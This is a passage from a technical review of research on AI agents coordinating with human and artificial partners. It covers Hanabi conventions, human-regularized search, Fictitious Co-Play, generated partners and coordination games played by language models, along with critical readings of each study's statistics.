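Hanabi is a better test of conventions than the kitchen game, where a cook can see most of what matters, because Hanabi players hold their cards facing outwards and see their partner's cards but not their own. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5, and the players work together to build each colour in order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited supply of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The maximum score is 25. Three wrong plays end the game, with a score of zero under the strict rules.

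Players convey more with each hint by agreeing on extra meanings. Carroll and colleagues mention AI agents that came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a convention no person would immediately understand.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much people rely on such meanings. In their example, hints show that a card is red or blue and isn't a 1. Eight unseen cards fit this description, but only three can be played next, so the card should fail with probability 5/8. They calculated this probability for every play in 425 recorded games and compared the average with the actual failure rate.

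Plays in human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. The gap was 16.4 points for people with AI partners and −0.6 points in simulated games between rule-based agents. The gap doesn't measure convention alone, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards also creates one. But some human plays are hard to explain without a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) reports 193 cases where a colour hint pointed to one card and the partner immediately played a different card that no hint had touched. Going by the literal information, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. They fit a convention called the *finesse*, which the players' online community teaches.

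Fukushima and Puphal also report that clones of human play keep the common conventions but lose those that only people use, such as the finesse. A clone would therefore misinterpret a finesse when playing as a teammate, and would give another agent little reason to learn what one means when used as a training partner.

### Staying close to human play

An agent trained as a best response to a clone can also learn habits that work only with the clone. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a clone on about 235,000 Hanabi games from a public website. The clone averaged 19.7 points with a copy of itself, and a best response to the clone averaged 23.2 with the clone. They suspect that the best response scored so high with a mediocre partner partly by exploiting the clone's flaws. For instance, it might find a strange hint that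 happens to make the clone play better but confuses a person.

Their solution builds on piKL, a method that looks for good moves while staying close to human play. Let *h* be everything the player has seen so far. piKL chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

π(*a* | *h*) · exp(*Q*(*h*, *a*)/λ),

where π is the clone's policy, *Q* is the number of points that a search expects after the action, and λ controls how closely to follow the clone. A large λ keeps the agent close to human play, and a small one lets it pursue points.

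For example, suppose the clone gives a familiar hint with probability 0.9 and an unusual one with probability 0.1, and the unusual hint's expected score from search is one point higher. piKL then gives the unusual hint 11% of the time with λ = 10, 23% with λ = 1 and almost always with λ = 0.1. In games like Hanabi, always taking the action with the highest piKL probability works better in practice. With that rule, piKL chooses the unusual hint only if its expected score is at least about 2.2λ points higher, which is 4.4 points with λ = 2 but only 0.22 with λ = 0.1.

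Hu and colleagues used this idea in three steps:

1. *Better human models.* They had piKL play 250,000 games with λ ranging from about 1 to 10 and trained a new model to imitate them. This gave them simulated partners of different skill levels who still played in a human way.
2. *A humanlike best response.* They trained an agent with these partners, using λ = 0.1. The agent was free to improve on human play but followed the original clone when two actions were worth nearly the same.
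3. *Search during the game.* With λ = 2, the agent mostly kept to what it had learned in the second step. It changed its move only when the search found a large difference, which can prevent serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

Fifty-six people of varying skill tested the full method, piKL3. Each played with piKL3, with an ordinary best response to the clone and with a human expert, in random order and without knowing which partner was which. The table leaves out two newcomers to the game.

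| Partner | Everyone | Beginners (17) | Intermediate players (23) | Experts (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 14.5 | 9.1 | 14.6 | 23.1 |
| Ordinary best response | 16.7 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| piKL3 | 17.2 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 19.3 |

The difference between the two AI agents was not significant. Hu and colleagues conclude that both outperformed the human experts, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The averages have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so piKL3's lead of 2.6 points is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, if we treat the averages as independent. Experts also did much better with each other than with either agent, probably because they share well-known conventions. The agents had learned from a website that few experts use.

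In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the ordinary best response (p = 0.097), and got perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games, respectively (p = 0.058). Both results favour staying close to human play, but neither reaches the usual threshold for significance. The experiment also can't show which of the three steps helped.

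### A clone as the test partner

Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) offers simulated people as test partners for anyone's Hanabi agent. The researchers first trained clones to imitate the players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online community. They then improved the clones through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the clones' original choices.

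The second stage made the simulated players much more reliable. The original clones scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games, because they made three wrong plays. After self-play, this happened in less than 0.5% of games. The simulated players also became slightly less realistic. The two-player versions predicted a person's next move 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the clones they came from. How often they hinted and how much information they had about the cards they played remained close to human levels.

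Developers who enter the challenge receive only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games to learn from.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Clone improved by self-play, staying close to human play | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the community's conventions in its instructions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
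| Best response to a clone of all the games | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| The simulated people with each other | 22.8 | 20.9 |

The clone's two uses differ most clearly in the two-player results. A clone of so few games was nearly useless as a teammate, but a best response to such a clone scored 19.4. An agent can apparently learn what people's hints mean by training with the clone, even if the clone's own mistakes would soon end the game. The kitchen clone that never made soup, by contrast, was a bad training partner too. A clone can play poorly and still be useful for training, but it has to do enough of the task for its partner to learn from it.

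More data makes the clone a better teammate. Clones trained on all the two-player games averaged about 19 points with copies of themselves, so the score of 2.1 was due to too few games as well as the limits of imitation. The best response also improved with more data, from 19.4 to 22.6, and nearly matched the simulated people. But with the larger dataset, its training partner and test partners came from the same recordings, which makes the test easier than playing with a stranger.

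With three players, the best response to a small clone scored lower than the clone improved by self-play, and DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than both. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training for Hanabi and played only 100 games instead of 1,000. Its score is a poor guide to what current models could do. Off-belief learning, which uses no human data, had the highest two-player score (21.0) among entries that kept to the data limit.

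Dizdarević and colleagues hadn't yet tested their simulated people against real people. If the simulated players have lost rare conventions such as the finesse, as other clones of human play have, an agent could do well in the challenge without learning those conventions.

### When people watch what the agent does

A clone's biggest weakness as a training partner may be that it doesn't try to work out what the other player is doing. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, describe a person and an AI agent who need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. The hydrant is closer to the person. An agent that expects the person to take the closest tool no matter what will make a long trip to the extinguisher. But if the person is watching, it is more efficient for the agent to head for the hydrant, because the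 person will see this and get the extinguisher. The partners complement each other in both plans, but the second works only if the person understands what the agent is about to do.

To train such an agent, Yu and colleagues added beliefs to a clone. The simulated person starts with a probability for each goal the agent might have and updates it after every move:

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) × the product of π(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*, goal) over all moves *i*.

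Here π is the probability that a player with that goal would make move *aᵢ* in situation *sᵢ*. If two goals seem equally likely at first, and a step to the left has probability 0.8 under the first and 0.4 under the second, the first goal's probability rises to 2/3 after one step left and 0.8 after two. The person assumes the agent moves the way people do, so π comes from a clone of human play.

The main experiment used a small grid where the person could reach either of two goals and the agent either of two others. They earned points if both reached stars or both reached triangles without colliding, so each had to work out which shape the other was heading for. In simulation, which agent did best depended on whether the partner paid attention.

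| Agent | Score with a plain clone | Score with a clone that infers the agent's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Best response to a plain clone | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Best response to a clone that infers goals | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Real people were more like the second kind of partner. In one experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five agents. Those who played with the belief-aware agent did significantly better than those with the ordinary best response, who did significantly better than those with the self-play agent (p < 0.0001 for both).

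The belief-aware agent's advantage presumably depends on people being able to read its moves, because a person who can tell what an agent is doing has a better chance of choosing the complementary part. In another experiment, 300 people watched recorded moves and guessed each player's goal. When the agents had trained only to reach their goals, people were right about 55% to 60% of the time, barely better than guessing between two goals. They did much better when Yu and colleagues rewarded agents for moves that would reveal the goal to someone with the modelled beliefs.

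The ordinary best response did not significantly outperform an agent trained with a varied population of artificial partners and no human data. On this task, then, a clone helped most when it also modelled how people interpret their partner.

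## Can an agent complement people it has never met?

An agent may learn to share a kitchen only with its training partners. Suppose two copies of an agent practise together until the one on the left always fills the pots with onions and the one on the right always serves. If a person then takes the place on the right and also fills pots, nobody serves.

Agents that practise with more varied partners score higher with partners they haven't met, including people. It's less clear that they score higher because they do the part of the task that the person isn't doing.

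### What cross-play reveals

A self-play score measures how well an agent does with a copy of itself. *Cross-play* pairs it with agents trained separately on the same task by the same method, but from different random starting points. These agents may have settled on different conventions.

Suppose ten agents learn separately to get around a circular kitchen, and five go clockwise while five go anticlockwise. Each does perfectly with a copy of itself. But only four of an agent's nine possible new partners go the same way, so it succeeds in 44% of cross-play pairings. Self-play can't reveal this problem, because a copy always goes the same way.

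The gap can be much larger. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested a task in which four agents start at the centre of a small grid and have to reach four different destinations. Agents trained by self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with separately trained agents. There are 24 ways to assign four agents to four destinations, and separately trained agents had no reason to settle on the same one.

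Self-play agents can do badly with unfamiliar partners even when each agent's role is fixed. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, one cook has to supply the ingredients and the other has to cook them, but self-play agents scored 200 points with copies of themselves and only 10 in cross-play. The cooks presumably also need to agree on details, such as which counter to pass things across.

An agent can have a small gap between the two scores and still be a poor partner. Another method tested in the same kitchen averaged 38 points in self-play and 43 in cross-play, so its agents did about equally poorly with everyone.

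### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a way to prepare an agent for strangers without recording any people. They call it *Fictitious Co-Play*, and it has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Since they never meet, they can settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from when it earned about half its final reward, and one from the end. This gives 96 partners, ranging from useless to expert.
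3. Freeze these partners so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning, with a partner drawn at random from the pool for each game. The new agent learns a best response to the pool as a whole.

If half the partners in the pool go clockwise and half go anticlockwise, an agent with a fixed direction gets stuck in half its games. An agent that watches its partner's first steps and then goes the same way can succeed in nearly all of them, so training favours watching. Because the frozen partners never change their habits, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

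In these kitchens, a range of skill among the training partners seems to have helped the agent more than a large number of separately trained partners. With a clone of human play as the test partner, the agent averaged 10.6 deliveries per game. Removing the early versions of its training partners, which left only experts, lowered the average to 4.7. Keeping the early versions but reducing the number of separate training runs from 32 to 4 lowered it only to 8.4.

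### How people did with it

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways and earned ten cents per dish. People delivered significantly more soup with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or an agent trained as the best response to a clone of human play (p < 0.001 for each).

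After every two games, participants also said which of the two partners they preferred. They preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, but the evidence was much weaker in the comparison with the clone-trained agent (p = 0.047) than in the comparison with the self-play agent (p < 0.001).

Human data may still be useful for training despite this result. The clone learned from only half of a small set of recordings, and it played worse in two of the five kitchens than in the others. The clone-trained agent also practised with a single clone, while its rival had 96 partners, so the result could reflect the variety of partners more than whether they were based on people. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

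### Generating new partners

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later found a different ranking in a harder kitchen it added, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. Of the existing methods tested with people there, the one that trains with a clone did best.

Their own method, GAMMA, creates new training partners instead of choosing from a fixed pool. It starts with recorded games between people or artificial agents and has four steps:

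1. An encoder reads a player's whole game and summarizes their style as a short list of numbers, *z*.
2. A decoder learns to predict the player's next action from *z* and the game so far.
3. To create a new partner, the computer draws a random *z* and keeps it for the whole game.
4. The agent trains by reinforcement learning with a new partner in each game.

The encoder and decoder learn together by minimizing

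−Σ ln *p*(*aₜ* | *z*, game so far) + β · KL(*q*(*z* | whole game) ‖ N(0, *I*)),

averaged over the recordings. The first part is the behavior cloning loss with *z* as an extra input. In the second, *q* is the encoder's estimate of the style, and KL measures how far it is from a standard bell curve, N(0, *I*). Keeping the two close makes it more likely that a random draw will produce a plausible player. The number β sets how much this matters.

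A generated partner, unlike a plain clone trained on mixed players, can keep going one way round a circular kitchen because *z* stays the same throughout the game. A *z* between two recorded styles can also produce a player who was never in the recordings.

Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in the two most complex kitchens. In the harder one, an agent trained with a strong population of artificial partners scored 64 with people. An agent trained with partners generated from the same population scored 88. The best version also used recordings of people to centre the random draws on human styles. It beat the best existing method by 60% in Counter Circuit and by 43% in the harder kitchen.

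However, the generator depends on the variety in its data. One of the artificial populations never learned to use tomatoes. The partners generated from it didn't use them either, and the resulting agent did poorly with people.

### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) kept self-play but trained their agents in many environments. A habit such as always passing onions over the left-hand counter may work in one kitchen and be impossible in the next, so agents have to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha and colleagues report that their agents cooperated successfully with people, although they had only practised with copies of themselves.

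Kang and colleagues leave the kitchen unchanged but train partners to behave as if part of it were closed. They choose a state *x* for a partner to avoid, such as standing on a particular square, and change its reward from *R* to

*R* − α / (‖*s′* − *x*‖ + ε).

Here ‖*s′* − *x*‖ is the distance between the next state and the one to avoid, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner that has to avoid the top of a circular path will tend to use the bottom. The main agent practises with these partners half the time and with copies of itself the other half. It doesn't know which state its partner is avoiding, so it has to respond to what the partner does.

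Keeping a partner away from the plates would make it useless rather than different, so the method estimates how much reward is lost by avoiding each state, Δ*V*. It then chooses states to avoid, with probability proportional to exp(−βΔ*V*), where β rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, if avoiding one state loses 3 points more than avoiding another, the first is chosen only about 5% as often.

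Kang and colleagues compared the methods in cross-play, with these average scores.

| How the agent trained | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| Generated partners | 74 | 142 | 182 | 129 |
| Many environments | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| Blocked states | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

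Tuning may explain part of the last method's lead. Kang and colleagues adjusted its settings for each environment but ran the earlier methods as published. They also trained their Fictitious Co-Play agent for 30 million steps, compared with a billion in the original study, though the two studies used different versions of the game.

Cross-play also pairs agents that trained in the same way, so each method is tested with different partners. This could help explain why generated partners did worse than Fictitious Co-Play in all four kitchens here, although Liang and colleagues found that adding generated partners to Fictitious Co-Play improved its results with people.

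Kang and colleagues then had 40 people play with the agents. The agent trained with blocked states scored highest in all five kitchens (p < 0.001). It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for how smoothly it worked with its partner. The same method therefore ranked first both with people and in cross-play.

### When should the agent lead?

An agent that trains only with frozen partners learns to follow, because none of them follow it. This is a disadvantage when a partner could switch to a better way of working. *ConventionPlay* addresses this by adding training partners that can adapt to some conventions but not others, so the agent has to find out what its partner can do before deciding whether to lead.

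Suppose a partner uses a convention worth 0.5 points per round when another is worth 1. In a 20-round game, following the partner earns 10 points. The agent could instead try the better convention for four rounds, which earn nothing if the partner doesn't switch. If the partner then switches, the remaining 16 rounds earn 16 points. If not, the agent returns to the partner's convention and those rounds earn 8. The attempt raises the expected score if the partner has more than a 25% chance of switching.

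In tests where some conventions were better than others, agents trained this way earned 10–50% more than earlier methods when their partners could adapt. They earned up to 5% less when their partners followed a single convention, because they tried to change partners that couldn't adapt.

The tests included no people, and two of the three tasks required partners to make the same choice, so they tested leadership more than complementary action. The third was a manufacturing task in which two agents had to divide the work. In its hardest version, the new agent scored 54 out of 100 with adaptable partners, while the best earlier method scored 14. The earlier agents often got stuck because each waited for the other to commit, so an agent that always defers can fail to complement a partner that is also waiting.

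Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, also train agents to improve on the team's current way of working. They first create a pool of teams, giving agents an extra reward for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. For example, if putting an onion on the counter raises the predicted chance of a follow-up from 0.2 to 0.7, the extra reward is 0.5. This encourages agents to set up work for each other, even when the soup is several steps away.

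A second network learns to recognize which team in the pool a game resembles. If *p*(*m*) is the probability it gives to team *m*, and *S*(*m*) is that team's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the current game has an estimated quality of

*Q* = Σ *p*(*m*) · *S*(*m*).

The agent earns a bonus when *Q* rises over the next few steps. Suppose the pool contains a weak team with a quality of 0.4 and a strong one with a quality of 0.9. If the game at first has an 80% resemblance to the weak team and later has a 70% resemblance to the strong one, *Q* rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and the bonus is based on that 0.25 increase.

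This produces a separate teacher for each position in the team, and the final agent learns to imitate all of them by behavior cloning.

Only ten people played with the agent in the one-person condition. In a kitchen that requires a long chain of hand-offs, they averaged 251 points with it, 217 with an agent trained with a varied population, and 174 with one trained with generated partners. The evidence for the difference between 251 and 174 is about as strong as a sample of ten allows. If the test was two-sided, the reported p-value of 0.0039 is possible only if all ten people did better with the new agent.

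The other results are less certain. The agent had no significant advantage in the other two kitchens. With ten two-person teams, it also did significantly better in only one of three kitchens, scoring 479 compared with 435 and 423 (p = 0.035 for both). The researchers corrected for the two comparisons within each kitchen but not for testing six combinations of kitchen and team size. With a stricter correction, only the advantage over generated partners in the long-chain kitchen would remain significant. The game waited for everyone to choose an action before moving on, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could cope with people's reaction times.

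### Slow partners and partners who can't do everything

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) gives simulated partners some of the limits that people have. Two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The simulated partners react after about 140 to 190 milliseconds, need time to recover between actions, and don't notice small changes in speed or tilt. Each of the 45 training partners has its own delays and sensitivity.

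To check whether these partners were realistic, the researchers compared their solo play with that of 20 people on 22 measures. On a combined measure, the limited partners differed from the people by 4.1 and ordinary agents by 7.4. Two random halves of the human group differed from each other by 1.2. The limits made the partners play more like people, but they were still easy to tell apart from people.

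Training with more realistic partners didn't produce a clearly better teammate. Simmons and colleagues tested their agent and the Fictitious Co-Play agent with types of partner that neither had trained with, and the two did about equally well. Their agent held up better when the type of partner changed, but the partners it had trained with were the hardest for every agent, so it had more room to improve with others.

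The 20 people in the pilot played alone, so it provides no evidence about teamwork. A study of 100 people with four kinds of agent was still only planned when the paper appeared in October 2026. It should show whether cross-play predicts which agents work best with people, which Simmons and colleagues say researchers rarely test directly. The task assigns the controls in advance, so the study won't test whether an agent can choose a complementary role.

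Instead of preparing for many kinds of partner, an agent can try to work out what its current partner is able to do. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, represent a partner as a list of abilities, each either present or absent. After each task, the agent updates its estimate as follows:

1. Draw a possible list of abilities, such as "can chop but can't deliver".
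2. Plan how the pair would do the task if this list were correct.
3. Compare the plan with what happened, and keep the list if the two are similar enough.
4. Repeat this many times. If 34 of 40 lists kept so far include chopping, the estimated probability that the partner can chop is 0.85.
5. Plan the next task with the abilities that seem likely enough, and carry out only the agent's own part.

The agent finds a complementary role directly, by planning to do what its partner can't. In a simulated household, the partner could correct the agent when their plans conflicted. At first, the partner corrected about 75% of the agent's actions. After several tasks, this fell below 30% for a partner with most abilities and below 5% for one with few.

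People are harder to read because someone who never chops may just prefer to do something else. Tisnikar and colleagues tested their method on 225 recordings of 15 people playing a version of Overcooked. Comparing each recording with several possible plans instead of one substantially improved the estimates. But they made these estimates offline, so the study doesn't show that people would work better with the agent. The lists also leave out differences in speed, which determined the best division of work in the earlier chopping and washing example.

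### Complementary roles or fewer collisions?

An agent can score higher with people without taking the role they need, by keeping out of their way or doing most of the work itself. The Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 8.6 deliveries across the five kitchens with untrained partners that acted more or less at random, and 10.6 with the clone of human play. Much of its success with the clone may therefore have come from its ability to work with little help.

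The person may also be the one who adapts. One of Strouse's participants said the most efficient games were the ones where the partner picked a role and kept to it, which let the participant take the other. The pair had complementary roles in those games, but the agent may not have been responding to the person at all.

A low collision count doesn't show that an agent complements its partner, because an agent that stands in a corner also rarely bumps into anyone. Strouse and colleagues also looked at which pots the players used. Their agent divided its work almost evenly between two pots, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one. Using both pots should make it easier for the agent to fit in with a person, but an agent could also do this without responding to its partner.

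*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measured how often one player's action made the other's possible. If one player puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up, that is an interdependence. It counts as *constructive* only if the onion ends up in a finished dish and the players don't just pass it back and forth.

Thirty-six people, including five for a pilot, were recruited to play with four agents that had trained with varied artificial partners. In Forced Coordination, where hand-offs are unavoidable, teams with more constructive hand-offs scored higher (r = 0.81). In Counter Circuit, where hand-offs are helpful but optional, the correlation was only 0.19. Each agent's teams averaged fewer than two constructive hand-offs per game there, and the agents did not pick up 70% to 98% of the objects that people had made available, compared with about 40% in Forced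 Coordination.

These percentages may overstate how often the agents ignored an offer of help, because the measure counts putting an onion on a counter as a possible hand-off, and a person might do this only to free their hands or save the onion for later. The measure also leaves out complementary work in which partners don't pass each other anything, such as searching different halves of a screen.

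More hand-offs don't necessarily make a better team. When Biswas and colleagues rewarded agents for constructive hand-offs during training, the agents made more of them but scored about the same on the task. Sheng and Paleja found that rewarding every hand-off can lead agents to pass objects back and forth without getting closer to a finished soup.

A more direct test would change the partner's role and see whether the agent's role changes too. Suppose an agent serves in 90% of games, whatever its partner does. If 80% of people prefer to fill the pots, the two will have different roles in 74% of games, even though the agent isn't responding to its partner. The test would compare how often the agent serves when its partner fills the pots with how often it serves when its partner serves. For this agent, the difference would be 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. For an agent that serves in 90% of games with a partner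 who fills the pots, but only 20% with one who serves, the difference would be 0.7.

Biswas and colleagues ran half of such a test in Counter Circuit, with a scripted partner that always put onions on the counter for the agent to cook. Two of the four agents, including the one trained by Fictitious Co-Play, made no constructive use of the onions and scored zero. The other two scored some points but left at least three quarters of the onions unused. They did not run the other half of the test, in which the partner waits at the pot for the agent to bring onions.

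## Do language-model agents divide work or duplicate it?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of human-written text, which is a form of behavior cloning, and later adjust it with feedback and reinforcement learning. Two copies of a model given the same task description tend to choose the same action. This similarity helped copies of GPT-5 understand each other's descriptions of tangrams, but it's a problem when they have to divide work.

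Pairing a language model with a copy of itself is a hard test of whether it can take a complementary role. The results may not carry over to human partners, because a person doesn't share the model's policy.

### Two copies, one choice each

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on small games without communication. Two copies of a model saw the payoffs and each chose one action, knowing only that the other player was running the same model. Some games rewarded them for choosing the same action and others for choosing different ones.

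The researchers compared each pair's total payoff, *a*, with a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Let *N* be the total payoff at the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same policy, *O* the best possible total and *W* the worst. The score is

(*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*, and (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*) otherwise.

A pair scores 0 for matching the Nash benchmark, 1 for the best possible outcome and −1 for the worst. Suppose two partners each earn 1 point if they choose different jobs and nothing if they choose the same one. At the Nash benchmark, each tosses a coin to choose, and together they average 1 point. If each instead chooses job A with probability 0.9, they differ only 18% of the time and average 0.36 points together, which gives a score of −0.64. In this game, a score below −0.5 means the partners chose different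 jobs less than a quarter of the time.

Several small open models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5 in the games that required different choices but above 0 when they had to match. The two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in almost every kind of game. GPT-5.6 Luna's results imply that it scored at least 0.86 when the players had to differ. In the two-job example, a score of 0.86 would mean choosing different jobs 93% of the time.

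Identical players choosing independently would differ at most half the time, so something must have distinguished the copies. Sinishaw and colleagues say the players had no index to break the tie, but also describe querying the copies as Players 1 and 2. If the models could see these labels, a rule such as "Player 1 takes A" would solve the game. The hosted models may have been better at finding and using such a small difference.

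The 11 open models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and the larger ones didn't consistently do better. The hosted models also ran on different systems and for different numbers of trials, so the comparison can't show how much of their lead came from greater ability. To save money, the researchers left the hosted models out of the games for teams of four to six agents. In those games, most open models fell below the benchmark when each agent had three actions to choose from.

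### Why predicting a copy fails

Yuan and colleagues gave pairs of agents several steps to coordinate instead of one. In each episode, two copies of the model Qwen3.5-35B had ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. The agents chose at the same time and couldn't communicate. In one version, an agent took a target only if its partner chose a different one. In another, both had to choose the same target, and a third version mixed the two rules.

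The agents' prompts differed only in a line that called one the leader and the other the follower. The researchers then varied how the agents reasoned about the task.

| How the agents reasoned | Success when they had to split | Success when they had to meet | Success with both kinds of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning about the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Predicting the partner | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
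| Reading the division of labour from the scene and the role | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

When they had to split the work, agents using plain reasoning took no balls on almost half of their steps. One agent alone could have taken all eight balls in eight steps, so adding a copy of it often made the result worse.

Predicting the partner's choice can fail when the partner is a copy, because both agents may make the same prediction. Suppose the red ball is the most obvious choice. The leader predicts that the follower will take red, so it chooses blue. The follower predicts the same of the leader and also chooses blue. After the collision, both may expect the other to try blue again and switch to red, so reasoning one step further doesn't help if both agents do it.

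When the agents had to choose different balls, they correctly predicted their partner's choice on only 34% of first steps and 31% of later ones, so watching the partner didn't improve their predictions. Prediction still raised the success rate, because randomness in the models' output sometimes led the agents to different predictions, and even wrong predictions can lead two agents to different balls.

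When the agents had to meet at the same ball, they predicted each other correctly about 92% of the time, but they did better with plain reasoning that involved no prediction. If several balls are equally obvious, each agent has to guess which one its partner will choose, and the two may guess differently and go to different balls. Without prediction, both might take the first ball on the list.

In the most successful method, Theory of Scene, each agent works out whether the roles already divide the work and whether a target needs one agent or both, without having to predict the other agent. It then divides the work for the whole team and does its own part. For example, both agents can list the remaining balls in the same order. If they have to meet, they take the first ball, and if they have to split up, the leader works through the first half of the list and the follower through the second.

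This makes the similarity between copies an advantage, because they are likely to derive the same division. But each copy still needs a label to determine which part to take. When Yuan and colleagues gave both agents the same description and removed the randomness from their output, the method succeeded in only 0.7% of episodes that required splitting. Labeling the agents "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and labeling them leader and follower raised it to 100%. When the agents had to meet instead, they succeeded in every episode, with or without labels.

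The method has an advantage over plain reasoning because its instructions name the kinds of coordination that a task might need, and its developers designed the ball game to test those kinds. But when the researchers gave the predicting agents the same guidance about roles and targets, their success at splitting rose to 88.7% while their success at meeting fell to 68.7%. Guidance alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and acting on a prediction seems to cause some of the trouble.

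The method also helped in a version of Overcooked. Two agents made an average of 3.67 dishes per episode with it, compared with 3.09 when they predicted each other and 2.41 with plain reasoning.

### When the partners differ

Small differences between the agents can reverse these results. When one agent saw the list of targets in reverse order, plain reasoning succeeded in 94.7% of the episodes that required splitting, up from 40.7%, but its success at meeting fell from 96.7% to zero. The agents had been choosing whatever came first on their list, so their success depended on whether the lists matched. A person and a robot looking at a table from opposite sides might also choose different targets by accident.

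When pairs mixed the methods, success depended on which agent used which. Pairs split successfully in 97.3% of episodes when the agent in the first position used plain reasoning and the one in the second used prediction, but in 74.0% when the methods were swapped, hardly better than two predicting agents. An agent can complement its partner by predicting it, but apparently not in every arrangement.

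Yuan and colleagues also paired predicting agents that ran on different models. Averaged over the three versions of the task, pairs that combined the original model with Gemma-4-26B succeeded 83.8% of the time, compared with 71.1% for two copies of the original model and 66.2% for pairs with a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B. An unlike partner removes the problem of predicting a copy, but it still has to be capable of doing its part.

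Different models can also disagree about what is obvious. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in which only Alice can see whether an animal is a cat or a dog. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can signal to Bob by turning on a light, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal.

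Signalling with the light earns 0 points on average if Bob always guesses and is equally likely to take it to mean "cat" or "dog", while removing the wall earns 5. But in one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", each treating its own choice as the usual one.

Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made them do worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. It turned on the light no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Newer models didn't reliably do better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. The game tests whether partners recognize that they have no shared convention, which is only one part of dividing work with a stranger.

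### Different roles in a group

Agents can also become different from one another over time. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1 played a version of the number-guessing game that Roberts and Goldstone gave to students. The agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with details such as occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

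Personas made lasting differences between agents more common, and the added instruction made them more common still. Some agents consistently proposed higher or lower numbers than others, or changed their numbers at a different rate. The personas also appeared in the agents' reasoning. One agent drew on its supposed experience of herding cattle to choose a number.

However, the three conditions didn't differ significantly in how often the groups reached the target.

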